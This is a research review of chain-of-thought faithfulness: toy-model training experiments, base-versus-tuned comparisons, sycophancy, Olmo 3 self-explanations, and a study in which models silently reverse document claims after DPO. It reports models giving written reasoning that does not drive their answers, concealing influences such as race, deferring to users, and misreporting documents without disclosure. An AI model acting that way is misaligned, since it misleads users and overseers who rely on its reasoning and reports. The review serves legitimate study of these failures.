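When a tuned model such as GPT-4 ignores the letters it has just decoded, it is hard to tell which stage of training caused this. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small model from scratch on examples they choose, using only next-token prediction, with no assistant tuning or reinforcement learning. If the model's written steps don't match its answer, the cause must be next-token training on those examples or the design of the network. The tasks are also simple enough for a program to check every step, so nobody has to judge whether the reasoning looks right.

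### A gap that opens and closes

Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, invented a knowledge base of 1,000 entities with a value for each of 20 attributes, much like a table of people's heights and ages. They trained a 12-layer transformer on all 20,000 facts, along with questions that require several facts at once. In the comparison task, a question might ask which of Alice, Bob and Chloe is tallest. The model learns to write their heights in order (65, 72, 68) and then the answer, Bob. In the sorting task, it writes each name with its height, then lists the names from shortest to tallest. (The real data use codes instead of names.)

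Training lasted up to 200,000 updates. The training questions covered 900 of the entities, and the test questions covered only the other 100. The training data included individual facts about those 100 but no comparisons involving them, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

Pengmei and colleagues measured unfaithfulness as a gap between two accuracies:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{answer right}) - P(\text{answer and all steps right})$$

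For a question with a single answer, the gap is the share of cases in which the answer is right but at least one step is wrong. It is near zero early in training, when the model gets almost nothing right. It then widens to a peak and closes as step accuracy catches up with answer accuracy. For questions about more entities, the gap peaks higher and closes later. By the end of training on the largest dataset, the model answered 96% of comparisons between three entities correctly and got 95% of the steps right.

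Pengmei and colleagues conclude that the model finds a shortcut to the answer before it learns to follow the steps. If so, next-token training can produce unfaithful reasoning, at least for a while, even when every worked example is correct.

### Whether the model really finds a shortcut

The simplest shortcut, naming one of the entities in the question at random, doesn't explain why the peak was higher on harder questions. With three entities, a model that guessed would be right a third of the time, whatever it wrote beforehand, which would widen the gap. But it would be right only a quarter of the time with four entities and a fifth with five, so guessing would make the peak lower on harder questions.

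A better explanation of the pattern may be that many mistakes in the steps don't change the answer. If the model writes 61 for Alice's height instead of 65, Bob is still the tallest. The gap counts this case as unfaithful, but the chain is faithful if the model chose Bob by comparing the three heights it had written.

To see how much this could matter, imagine a model with no shortcut at all. It always picks the largest value it has written. It writes each value correctly 80% of the time and otherwise writes a random one. If the values are spread evenly and there are no ties, the model would get these results:

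| Entities compared | All steps right | Answer right | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2% | 81.5% | 30.3 |
| 4 | 41.0% | 78.3% | 37.3 |
| 5 | 32.8% | 76.2% | 43.4 |

The gap grows with the number of entities because there are more values to get wrong, and most of them don't decide the winner. As the model gets better at recalling values, the gap rises, peaks and then closes. It peaks when about 45% of the values are right with three entities, and about 65% with five. The peak rises only from about 47 to 50 points, so a much larger rise would need some other cause.

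This invented model doesn't explain why the peak in the comparison task was also higher when the training data contained more comparison questions for each single fact. The model's peak depends only on the number of entities, so this result may point to a real shortcut.

A model can learn to reach the answer directly. One that Pengmei and colleagues trained without any written steps eventually got 91% of three-way comparisons right, but it learned slowly. On the smallest dataset, its fitted learning curve for finding the largest value reached half its ceiling after about 120,000 updates, compared with 16,000 for the model trained on steps. If the model trained on steps used a shortcut early in training, it must have learned that shortcut far faster than a model that had nothing else to learn.

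The gap is even harder to interpret in the sorting task, because the researchers gave partial credit for the final order but gave credit for the full sequence only if all of it was right. Suppose the model writes all three heights correctly but then orders the people Chloe, Alice, Bob instead of Alice, Chloe, Bob. The final order earns a third of a point because Bob is in the right place, while the full sequence earns nothing. Partial credit therefore widens the gap even though every step is right.

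There is also little sign of a direct route for sorting. After the full 200,000 updates, the model trained without steps scored 18% with three entities and 4% with four. A random order would be exactly right 1/6 (17%) and 1/24 (4%) of the time, so this model seems to have learned almost nothing about sorting entities it hadn't sorted before.

Pengmei and colleagues offer one more piece of evidence. In both tasks, accuracy on the steps rises faster than accuracy on the answers. They infer that the model takes shortcuts even when it already has the knowledge it needs to reason faithfully. But if a chain counts as right only when every step is right, and the answer gets no partial credit, then

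$$P(\text{answer right}) - P(\text{steps right}) = P(\text{answer right, steps wrong}) - P(\text{steps right, answer wrong})$$

When the steps are more accurate than the answers, the left side is negative, so the model must write correct steps and fail to use them more often than it writes wrong steps and still reaches the correct answer. A shortcut would instead produce correct answers after wrong steps.

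The paper's definition of the step score is unclear, and the score may instead give credit for each correct value. If so, the invented model shows the same pattern without using a shortcut. With five entities, it gets 80% of the values right but only 76.2% of the answers.

The same paper includes a task in which the model had to find the one entity that met two or three conditions. With one format for the steps, it listed the candidates for each condition perfectly but named the right entity only 1% of the time, even though a reader could have worked out the answer from those lists.

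The gap shows that right answers can follow wrong steps after next-token training alone, but it doesn't establish that the model ignored its steps. The gap's closing doesn't show that the model came to rely on them either, because a model that worked out the answer separately would also have no gap once it got both the steps and the answer right. An intervention test can distinguish a model that relies on its steps from one that works out the answer separately.

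### Following a step or skipping it

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, ran this test on three-layer transformers that learned a kind of clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at 97. A typical training example is

$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 18 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96$$

A model can get the last number by subtracting 19 from the 18 in the written step, or by working from the original question instead. If every example is correct, both methods give the same training loss. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 18 with a random number, models trained on correct examples almost always changed their answers, which showed that they had learned to use the written step.

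The paper attributes this to a preference for simple rules, since using the step takes one operation and skipping it takes two. To test this, the researchers made the question longer, so that skipping the step took three operations. The models then kept using their steps even when more of the steps in the training data were wrong. The models still preferred the simpler expression when the researchers put it before the longer one, so they weren't just using whatever came last.

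This is some of the best evidence that next-token training can produce faithful reasoning. The preference for simple rules may also help explain why large models rely more on their chains of thought for harder problems.

Wang and colleagues then added errors to the training data. In some examples they replaced a number in the question, and in others they replaced the result in the written step. The final answer stayed as it was before the change. Suppose that 1% of questions and 10% of steps contain an error. When the question and the step point to different answers, the odds that the step is the one at fault are

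$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.10}{0.01 \times 0.90} = 11$$

A model that predicts this text well should therefore ignore the step whenever it conflicts with the question. Models trained on these data first followed the step, then became very uncertain whenever the step and the question disagreed, and finally learned to answer from the question. When errors were equally common in questions and steps, training ended in the uncertain phase. When errors were more common in questions, the models kept following the steps.

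When only a few steps were wrong, the models kept following the worked steps, even though skipping them would have lowered the loss slightly. Above a certain error rate, they abruptly switched to skipping the steps. The point in training when a model switched varied between runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

Longer training thus made Wang and colleagues' models less faithful, but it closed the gap that Pengmei and colleagues measured. The two results are compatible because the steps in the knowledge-base experiments were always right, so nothing in training taught the model to disregard them. The papers also measured different things, and only the arithmetic experiments tested whether the answer depended on the step.

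Which result applies better to pretraining depends partly on how people's mistakes appear in text. An author's mistake usually carries through to the answer, which teaches a model to follow the written step. But if an author types 81 for 18 and then copies the right answer from their notes, the model learns to ignore the step. The errors in this experiment were all like that typo. Web text contains both kinds of mistake, and neither paper measures how common each is.

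### Reasoning text from another problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models on steps that belonged to a different problem. The models were transformers of about 380 million parameters, trained to find paths through mazes. The steps came from A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. The model wrote a record of the search and then the path, and a program checked both.

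Models trained on the correct records sometimes found a valid path after an invalid search. For a model trained and tested on one kind of maze, 97.7% of the searches that led to a valid path were valid themselves. For another kind, the share was 81.1%. In a separate experiment on difficulty, the share fell from 93.2% on the easiest mazes to 51.8% on the hardest.

This decline resembles the effect of comparing more entities. The checker rejected a search record if it contained a single invalid operation. Each operation takes five tokens, so a record of 3,500 tokens contains about 700 operations. If each operation were valid 99.9% of the time, only about 50% of such records would be valid (0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50). One invalid operation among 700 may not affect the path, so the model may still have used a record that the checker rejected.

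The second experiment is more convincing. Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the records so that each maze came with the search from a different maze but kept its own correct path as the answer. The table shows how many valid paths models trained on these records found in new mazes of the same kind.

| Training data | Valid paths, first kind of maze | Valid paths, second kind of maze |
|---|---|---|
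| Correct search, then path | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Search of a different maze, then path | 83.3% | 89.1% |

When the researchers trained a model on the first kind of maze without search records, it found only 10.0% of the paths. Training on irrelevant records therefore helped greatly, even though none of the searches these models wrote was valid for the maze they were solving. The extra tokens may have helped by giving the model more forward passes before its answer. But replacing a small share of correct records with irrelevant ones lowered accuracy, which rose again only when irrelevant records made up much more of the data.

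Next-token training alone taught these models to write text that couldn't explain their answers. The searches in their training data were of other mazes and contained no information about the right path, so training gave the models no reason to base their paths on those searches.

In this experiment, accuracy rose just as much when the training steps came from unrelated problems. An increase in accuracy after training on written steps therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to reason with them. The training data is not a model of web text, however, because mathematics textbooks don't pair problems with the wrong solutions.

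### Facts that appear together in the training data

Even when the steps in a corpus are correct and relevant, a model may not need them. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) asked in *Why think step by step?* what kind of training data makes written steps useful. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France says that the capital is Paris, and its page on Paris describes the climate. When no page mentions France together with its capital's climate, a model will do better if it first writes that the capital is Paris.

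In terms of probability, a model that needs the chance of C given A can go through an intermediate fact B:

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

Suppose heavy rain floods a road 90% of the time, and the bus is late 80% of the time when the road floods and 10% when it doesn't. The chance of a late bus in heavy rain is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%. A model that has read about rain and floods, and about floods and buses, but never about rain and buses, has learned enough to calculate this. But when it answers directly, it tends to give the overall rate of late buses, which might be only 20%.

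Prystawski and colleagues tested this with networks of 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, in which some variables directly influenced others. They trained a ten-layer transformer from scratch on a million samples from each network. Each sample included only a small neighbourhood of closely connected variables. They also chose 25 pairs of variables that were strongly related but not directly connected, and never put both variables of a pair in the same sample.

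They then gave the trained model the value of one variable in a pair and asked for the probability of the other. The model either answered directly or first wrote values for other variables that it chose. The researchers averaged the second kind of answer over ten attempts.

Writing the intermediate variables made the answers much more accurate, and letting the model choose them worked about as well as supplying the ideal ones. Irrelevant variables didn't help, so the benefit came from the content of the steps and not just their length. This finding differs from the maze result, perhaps because these models had trained on text in which nearby variables were related.

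The benefit of written steps disappeared when the researchers changed which variables appeared together in the training data. In one version, each sample showed nearly all the variables at once, and the steps made almost no difference. In another, the samples still showed small groups, but the groups came from the connections of a different network. The variables in a group then had little influence on one another, so the model never learned reliable links it could chain together.

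For strongly related pairs that appeared together in the neighbourhood samples, the model barely needed intermediate steps. Its direct answers had a typical error of about 6 percentage points (the square root of the reported mean squared error). If it had been asked to write a chain of intermediate variables for such a pair, it could already have given a good answer before writing the chain.

Prystawski and colleagues measured whether written steps help, not whether they are faithful. A model might still follow steps it doesn't need, as the simplest arithmetic models did. But they identified one condition for post-hoc reasoning that depends on the pretraining data. If the question and the answer often appear together, training rewards the model for learning a direct link between them. If they appear only in separate documents, the model has to connect them through intermediate steps, and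 writing those steps down helps.

This would explain some differences between questions that seem equally hard to a person. A model may have read about the weather in Paris on thousands of pages that also mention France, so writing that Paris is the capital adds nothing. For a small country whose capital few people write about, naming the capital could determine the answer. Researchers could test this on a base model with a public training corpus. They would count how often each question's subject and answer appear together in the corpus, then replace the intermediate fact in the model's written reasoning with a false one. If the account is right, the answer should change more often for pairs that rarely appear together.

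### From small models to real pretraining

These experiments give much better evidence about causes than tests on finished assistants do, but the small models they use are much less like ordinary language models. They learned one task in one fixed format, and each question came with a single correct chain. In web text, people explain the same answer in many ways, skip steps, argue, and make mistakes. Knowledge from other subjects may also give a large model a direct route to the answer. Pengmei and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't test how large-scale pretraining on natural language affects written reasoning.

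The amount of repetition also differs. The knowledge-base experiments ran 200,000 updates of 256 examples each, or about 51 million examples, on a dataset of fewer than 300,000, so the model saw each example nearly 200 times. Pengmei and colleagues warn that a model that goes through its data only once might finish training before the gap closes. That is possible for rare kinds of reasoning, but a large corpus contains many different problems that use the same method, and a model may need less repetition when its data is more varied. It also isn't clear that the gap shows a shortcut, for the reasons above.

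Like pretraining, midtraining and supervised fine-tuning use next-token training on worked steps. Wang and colleagues think their warning about long training applies especially to fine-tuning. A small model that learns to skip its steps shows that next-token prediction can cause this habit, but it doesn't show which training stage causes it in a large model.

The most direct test would be to change one large model's written steps repeatedly during pretraining and check whether its answers change. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a study. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026) comes closest, but its models were small and fine-tuned on specific tasks, and most of them reasoned in their internal activations instead of in text.

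In one task, the model read a list of links and had to say which of two places could be reached. Jin and colleagues changed a single link so that the other place became the correct answer. Over one ten-epoch stretch of training, a version of GPT-2 improved from 72.8% to 90.6% on the original questions. But of the questions it got right, the share it also got right after the link was changed fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. The drop came later when the researchers waited longer before replacing more of the written steps with internal activations, which suggests that this change in training caused the drop.

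The test changes the question rather than the reasoning, and these models had little written reasoning left that could be unfaithful. But it shows why measuring accuracy throughout pretraining wouldn't be enough. A model's accuracy can keep rising while its answers depend less on the facts that should determine them, and an evaluation of the finished model would not show when that began.

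## Comparing base models with their tuned versions

Some developers release a copy of a model from each stage of training, and researchers can compare these copies to find which stage introduced a habit. If a base model already leaves a hint out of its written reasoning, the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can't have caused that omission. Preference tuning produced the omission if it first appears in the copy released after that stage.

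These inferences are sound but narrow. A tuned model may share a habit with its base model without having inherited it. For instance, a base model might not mention a professor's suggestion because textbook solutions rarely mention such things, while its tuned version might not mention it because human raters preferred answers that sounded independent. Tuning would then have changed the cause of the omission, but comparing omission rates wouldn't reveal this. The effect of a training stage also depends on the model it starts from. The same preference data might produce an omission in one base model but not in another that never learned the underlying bias.

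### What can distort the comparison

A base model continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions, so testers usually put worked examples in its prompt. If every example ends with the answer that its steps imply, the model can copy that pattern as well as the format. A tester who gives examples only to the base model can't separate their effect from the effect of tuning. Giving both versions the same examples is fairer, although people rarely use tuned models that way. The source of the examples also matters. Arcuschin and colleagues, for instance, gave a base Llama model examples that a tuned Llama model had written.

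Base models also fail many tasks for lack of skill. Suppose a tester replaces a model's reasoning with nonsense and measures how far its accuracy falls. A model that got only 5% of the questions right can lose at most 5 percentage points, so its answers will seem not to depend on the reasoning even if they depend on it completely. Low skill can also distort hint tests. A weak model rarely favors one answer strongly, so hints change its answers more often and it has more chances to leave a hint out of its reasoning.

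These comparisons also depend on what the base model was trained on. Olmo 3's midtraining data included instructions and thinking traces, so its base model was already trained on a lot of assistant-style text. Mistral-7B and Llama 2, which appear in the older comparisons below, came out in 2023, before developers could copy traces from today's reasoning models. Their training data may include some chatbot output from the web, but their behavior more likely comes from text that people wrote.

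### Whether tuned models rely less on their reasoning

Lanham and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that base models would show less post-hoc reasoning, partly because of what RLHF rewards. RLHF favours the response that people judge best overall, and people may prefer a right answer that comes after faulty reasoning to a wrong answer that follows from it. If the conjecture is correct, inserting a mistake into the written reasoning should change a base model's answer more often than a tuned model's.

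Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, ran a similar test on a range of base and tuned models. They changed either the question or the reasoning and measured how many right answers were lost. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers correctly when given question $i$ and chain $j$, where 0 stands for the original and 1 for the altered version. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{00} - Y_{10}] \qquad\qquad \text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{00} - Y_{01}]$$

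One of the researchers' questions is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. According to the original chain, the two gods represent different elements and come from different mythologies. The altered question replaces Vulcan with Neptune, and according to its chain, Poseidon and Neptune have similar roles. To measure the indirect effect, the researchers kept the question about Vulcan but gave the model the chain about Neptune. A model that changes its answer is following the chain. To measure the direct effect, they changed the question and kept the original chain.

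GPT-4 wrote all the chains in this comparison, so each model had to reason from text it hadn't written. The table gives the effects in percentage points for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that draw on general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The models had worked examples only in the fourth row.

| Model | StrategyQA, indirect | StrategyQA, direct | GSM8K, indirect | GSM8K, direct |
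|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (base) | 21.2 | 17.9 | 25.1 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 31.6 | 31.9 | 35.5 | 4.7 |
| Llama 2 7B (base) | 24.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama 2 7B (base), with worked examples | 24.9 | 10.0 | 45.6 | 0.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat (tuned with RLHF) | 8.4 | 30.5 | 1.4 | 36.7 |

On a third task, about cause and effect, the smaller models did little better than guess, so the results say little.

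Paul and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, makes models rely more on their reasoning, and that human feedback may make them rely on it less. The Mistral results only weakly support the first claim. Both effects rose on StrategyQA, which could mean that the tuned model answered more questions correctly and so had more correct answers that could become wrong. The Llama results also show how much a base model's score depends on the prompt. Worked examples raised its indirect effect on GSM8K by 18.1 points, while instruction tuning raised Mistral's by 10.4. The base Mistral model may have scored low because nothing in its prompt showed it how to use a chain of reasoning.

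On GSM8K, the Llama chat model lost 36.7 points of accuracy when the researchers changed the question, but only 1.4 points when they gave it the wrong reasoning chain instead. Lanham and colleagues predicted this pattern. Lack of skill can't explain it, because the model must have answered at least 36.7% of the original questions correctly to lose that many points.

RLHF doesn't always have this effect. ChatGPT and Stable Vicuna-13B, both tuned with RLHF, lost 57.8 and 45.1 points on the same test. Llama 2 Chat also had supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. A model that keeps its answer after reading a wrong chain isn't necessarily writing unfaithful reasoning. GPT-4 often treated the altered steps in mathematics problems as mistakes and then wrote correct ones. These corrections lower the indirect effect, even though readers can see them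 in the text.

### One model at three stages

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, separated the training stages more cleanly by comparing a base Mistral-7B with one version trained with supervised fine-tuning and another trained with DPO as well. They gave all three the same four worked examples. In one test, they replaced the model's reasoning with random reasoning. In the other, they added a line such as "I think the answer is w", where w was wrong.

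They measured each effect as a share of the accuracy the model could lose. For example, random reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, from 70.8% to 62.6%. The relative effect is

$$\frac{0.708 - 0.626}{0.708} \approx 11.6\%$$

A change that raised a model's accuracy counted as having zero effect. The table averages Mistral's results over six tasks: nine-digit addition, three-digit multiplication, GSM8K and three sets of logic problems.

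| Version of Mistral-7B | Effect of random reasoning | Effect of a wrong suggestion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.9% | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 32.4% | 39.4% | 30.0% |
| After DPO | 30.1% | 19.7% | 27.5% |

(The paper's text gives a lower figure than 30.1% for the DPO model, but 30.1% is the average of its six results.)

Fu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning weakened the link between the reasoning and the answer, and that DPO weakened it further while making the model less sensitive to irrelevant suggestions. They consider it ideal for the reasoning to have a statistically significant effect on the answer and for the suggestion to have none. The base model showed this pattern on three of the six tasks, the fine-tuned model on none, and the DPO model on one.

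The results for individual tasks make the averages less convincing. ProofWriter accounts for 71% of the drop in the first column between the base model and the fine-tuned one. With random reasoning, the base model lost 32% of its right answers on that set and the fine-tuned model lost none. On GSM8K, the loss barely changed across the three stages, at 98.2%, 97.1% and 96.3%.

Addition distorts the averages in the second column. On that task, a wrong suggestion removed 100% of the base model's right answers, yet the effect wasn't statistically significant. With 500 questions, this can happen only if the model got fewer than ten right to begin with. Losing three right answers out of three is a relative effect of 100%, and it counts as much toward the average as a result based on hundreds of right answers. Without addition, the averages for the three stages are 24.3%, 27.3% and 23.7%, and DPO's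 apparent improvement over the base model nearly disappears.

Fine-tuning made the model more open to suggestion on most tasks. A wrong suggestion had a statistically significant effect on only one of the six tasks for the base model, but on all six for the fine-tuned one. On multiplication, for example, the effect rose from 6.8% to 57.7%. The average effect barely changed because the effect on ProofWriter fell from 87.8% to 12.0%. After DPO, the effect was again significant on only one task, but this model also got fewer questions right, which makes a significant result harder to obtain.

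Worked examples can shift these measures as much as a stage of training does. When Fu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 four examples instead of none, the average effect of random reasoning rose from 40.3% to 47.3%, and that of a wrong suggestion fell from 16.2% to 5.7%. The base, fine-tuned and DPO versions of Mistral all had the same examples, so comparing them is fair. But a fine-tuned model might behave quite differently when users question it without examples.

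### Why the two Mistral comparisons disagree

One paper reports that instruction tuning strengthened the link between Mistral's reasoning and its answers, while the other reports that fine-tuning weakened it. Much of the disagreement could come from how they measure lost answers. Paul and colleagues use percentage points, while Fu and colleagues use the share of right answers that are lost.

If a base model solves 30% of problems with a good chain of reasoning and 3% with a bad one, and a tuned model solves 80% and 40%, the base model loses 27 points and the tuned model loses 40. By this measure, tuning seems to have strengthened the link between reasoning and answers. But the base model loses 90% of its right answers and the tuned model only 50%, so in relative terms tuning seems to have weakened the link. The relative measure better reflects how much a model's right answers depend on its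 reasoning, but it becomes unreliable when there are very few right answers, as with addition.

The two papers share only one task, GSM8K, and their results on it may not conflict. If a bad chain removes nearly all of a model's right answers, the loss in points roughly equals the model's accuracy. Mistral's loss rose from 25.1 to 35.5 points with instruction tuning, but this could be just because the tuned version solved more problems, with both versions depending almost completely on the chain.

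The papers also used different tuned versions of Mistral and tested them in different ways. A chain about Neptune is a sensible argument that answers another question, whereas random reasoning may be so irrelevant that a model can recognize it should be ignored. Fine-tuning might teach a model to ignore nonsense without making it any less likely to follow a coherent mistake. On ProofWriter, the model would then appear to rely less on reasoning, even though most users would welcome the change.

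These comparisons give the conjecture some support, mainly from Llama 2 Chat, but they don't establish a general rule that tuning weakens the link between a model's written reasoning and its answers. On school mathematics, the three versions of Mistral hardly differ.

### Whether base models agree with users

The effect of wrong suggestions on the fine-tuned Mistral model is relevant to an older dispute among researchers about whether models already tend to agree with users after pretraining. Models such as GPT-3.5 often adopt a user's suggested answer without mentioning the suggestion.

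In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues asked models questions that began with a short biography of the user, which made the user's likely opinion clear. Larger models matched the user's views in their answers more often than smaller ones. Models that had not yet been through RLHF did this too, and RLHF didn't remove the tendency.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist later put questions from the same collection to OpenAI's base models. The resulting post, *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size* (2023), reports that these models had little or no tendency to agree with users and that the tendency did not increase with model size. Some of OpenAI's tuned models did agree with users.

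Both sides may be right about the models they tested, because different companies pretrain on different text. The questions imitate a conversation between a person and an assistant, so a base model trained on many conversations in which the assistant defers to the user may defer too, while one trained mostly on articles and forum arguments may be less likely to. This is a guess, but it fits the idea that a habit can come from pretraining without being an inevitable result of predicting text. If it is right, newer base models, which have instruction data in their midtraining, are more likely to agree with users than older ones.

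The Mistral results favour nostalgebraist's view, since the base model was reliably swayed on only one task and the fine-tuned model on every task. They also suggest that supervised fine-tuning can create much of the tendency before any training on human preferences. However, the results come from one model family and may not hold for others.

These results don't show whether base models mention a user's influence in their written reasoning. The biography questions require only an answer, with no reasoning, and Fu and colleagues counted lost answers without checking whether the reasoning mentioned the suggestion.

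### Explanations at each stage of Olmo 3

Mayne and colleagues tested self-explanations throughout Olmo 3's training, including at a checkpoint from before midtraining. They scored the explanations by normalized simulatability gain, the share of an observer's prediction errors that reading an explanation removes. They tested models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Think branch, which reasons at length before answering, and the Instruct branch, which doesn't. Both branches start with supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning. The Instruct models are then fine-tuned again on ordinary responses, and each branch ends with its own preference tuning and outcome RL.

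The score stayed flat or fell between the end of pretraining and the finished base model. It rose through the later stages in both branches and at both sizes. The 32-billion-parameter Think model reached its highest score, 34.3%, after an extended period of outcome RL. The main exception was the second round of fine-tuning in the Instruct branch, which lowered the score below that of the model it started from.

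Olmo 3's explanations became more useful for predicting its behaviour after tuning. They should have become less useful if tuning were the main reason that models' explanations fail to match their behaviour. The result fits the imitation argument, which traces the mismatch to pretraining. The thinking traces in midtraining probably didn't improve Olmo's self-explanations by themselves, since the score didn't rise at that point.

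However, Olmo 3 may score higher just because it became better at writing explanations, not because it knows itself better. Among the tuned Qwen 3 models, the score rises steadily with size, and Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models in general explain themselves poorly. An observer can learn little from a base model that rambles or loses track of the question, whatever the model knows about its own decisions.

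Consistency could also raise the score, because randomness in a model's answers limits it to

$$\text{highest possible NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of an observer who always predicts the model's most likely answer, and $A_{\text{without}}$ is the accuracy of ordinary observers who haven't read the explanation. Suppose $A_{\text{without}}$ is 65%. If a base model gives its most likely answer 75% of the time, the highest possible score is 0.10 / 0.35 ≈ 29%. If tuning raises that 75% to 95%, the highest possible score rises to 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 86%, even if the explanations are no better. In practice, $A_{\text{without}}$ would change too. Mayne and colleagues didn't report this limit for the Olmo checkpoints.

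They also did not report how well another model's explanations would have predicted each checkpoint's decisions. For finished models, explanations from another model gave most of the benefit. If tuning made Olmo 3 decide more like other models, sensible explanations from any source would have predicted its decisions better, and the score would have risen even if Olmo 3 had learned nothing about itself.

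The drop after the second round of fine-tuning is harder to explain by skill, because that round was meant to produce a better assistant. The training text may have contributed to the drop, since any reasons in the example responses belonged to whoever or whatever wrote them, not to the model. But the first round used the same kind of objective and didn't lower the score in this way.

The loss of long reasoning may explain part of the drop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.9% with reasoning switched off and 39.8% at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-5.2 gained about 5 points from the same change. A model that has just written out its thinking can look back at it when explaining itself, but the Instruct models had been trained to stop writing out their thinking.

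These results are consistent with the evidence that tuning can weaken a model's reliance on its chain of thought. Suppose a tuned model diagnoses probable diabetes from a high glucose level before it writes any reasoning. Mistakes in its chain of thought could then leave the diagnosis unchanged, so the model would do badly on an intervention test. Its explanation could still correctly identify glucose as the main factor, which would let a reader predict its next diagnosis. Pretraining and tuning may therefore have opposite effects on these two kinds of faithfulness.

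Olmo 3 is also only one model family, and Mayne and colleagues say the result indicates that later training may help. Their questions require short decisions about subjects such as patients and employees, and don't test whether a model reports a hint or follows its own steps in mathematics.

### Whether safety training teaches concealment

A rival theory is that later training teaches models to be unfaithful by punishing honest explanations. For example, developers don't want a model to say it predicted a low income because of someone's race. If training penalises the statement more effectively than the bias, the model may keep using race but stop mentioning it. Lanham and colleagues raised the related possibility that RLHF could push a model to disguise reasoning that the judge would mark down.

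If this happened often, explanations should be especially misleading about sensitive characteristics. In the income predictions discussed earlier, they weren't. Mayne and colleagues measured this with a relative risk, where "misleading" means that an explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction:

$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{P(\text{misleading} \mid \text{detail changed})}{P(\text{misleading} \mid \text{detail unchanged})}$$

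The value was about 1.0 for race, sex and age, so changing them made no difference. It was 1.4 or 1.6 for education and 1.25 or 1.29 for occupation (the paper's text and chart give different figures).

This counts against widespread concealment, at least in this task, but it doesn't show that the models never concealed anything. The relative risk would also be near 1 if a model rarely used race in the first place. For example, suppose 7% of explanations mislead all the observers when race stays the same. If changing race secretly altered the answer in one more case out of every hundred, and the explanation misled all the observers each time, the rate would rise only to about 8%, for a relative risk of 1.14.

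The alternative explanation, that models struggle to describe the considerations that matter most to a decision, doesn't fit every task either. It fits the predictions about income and about employees leaving a company, where the models' explanations tended to get the more influential details wrong. In the breast cancer questions, the tumour's degree of malignancy influenced the models' answers most, but its relative risk was close to 1. In the diabetes questions, a detail's influence was almost unrelated to whether explanations got it wrong.

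Questions about social bias give the concealment account more support. Mayne and colleagues ran a smaller test with questions designed to reveal stereotypes. In one, a professor and a truck driver are helping to raise money. The truck driver asks for advice, the professor makes mistakes in the paperwork, and the model has to say who is incompetent or that it can't tell. Explanations removed only 9.4% of the observers' errors for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both models on the main questions. The average for moral dilemmas was similarly low. But changing the social status or similar value of the people in those dilemmas gave a relative risk of only about 1.1.

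Low scores on these subjects could come from concealment, but models might also answer such questions less consistently or for reasons that are harder to summarise. All the models tested had been tuned, so the results can't show whether the low scores began with safety training. Testing the Olmo checkpoints on the same questions would help. If safety training teaches concealment, explanations should get worse on questions about bias while they improve on questions about diabetes.

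### When a model rewrites what it was asked to report

The strongest evidence that later training makes models less faithful concerns a different kind of faithfulness. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh et al., 2026) studies whether models accurately report what a document says. A model counts as faithful if it reproduces the document's claim, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer.

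The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents in the style of institutional reports. The documents in each pair differ only in their main claim, which matches models' beliefs in one document and contradicts them in the other. For instance, a large study might find that antibiotics don't cure colds in one document and that they do in the other. Each model summarised both documents. The "FaithGap" is the percentage of faithful summaries for documents that match models' beliefs minus the percentage for documents that contradict them.

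| Model | Gap after supervised fine-tuning, in points | Gap after DPO, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 |

The errors also became harder to notice. In 6.2% of its summaries of documents about health misinformation, social bias and similar subjects, the fine-tuned Tulu 3 70B reversed the document's claim without disclosing the change. After DPO, the share rose to 46.9%.

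An experiment on the preference data gives good evidence that DPO caused much of this. Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the preference pairs so that training favoured faithful summaries of documents the model disagreed with, then ran DPO again. The gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7. Preference data can therefore greatly reduce or increase this kind of unfaithfulness, even with the same base model.

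The evidence that safety data in particular cause the gap is weaker. After DPO, the gap was 21.8 points for a Llama 3.1 8B base model trained with safety data and 20.2 for one trained without them. Removing the data improved faithfulness by 7.5 points on safety-related subjects after DPO, but slightly reduced it on mathematics and plain facts. Most of the overall gap must therefore have another source, possibly knowledge gained in pretraining. Models reported claims about disputed moral or political questions almost equally faithfully whichever side the document took, presumably because their training had not strongly favored either side.

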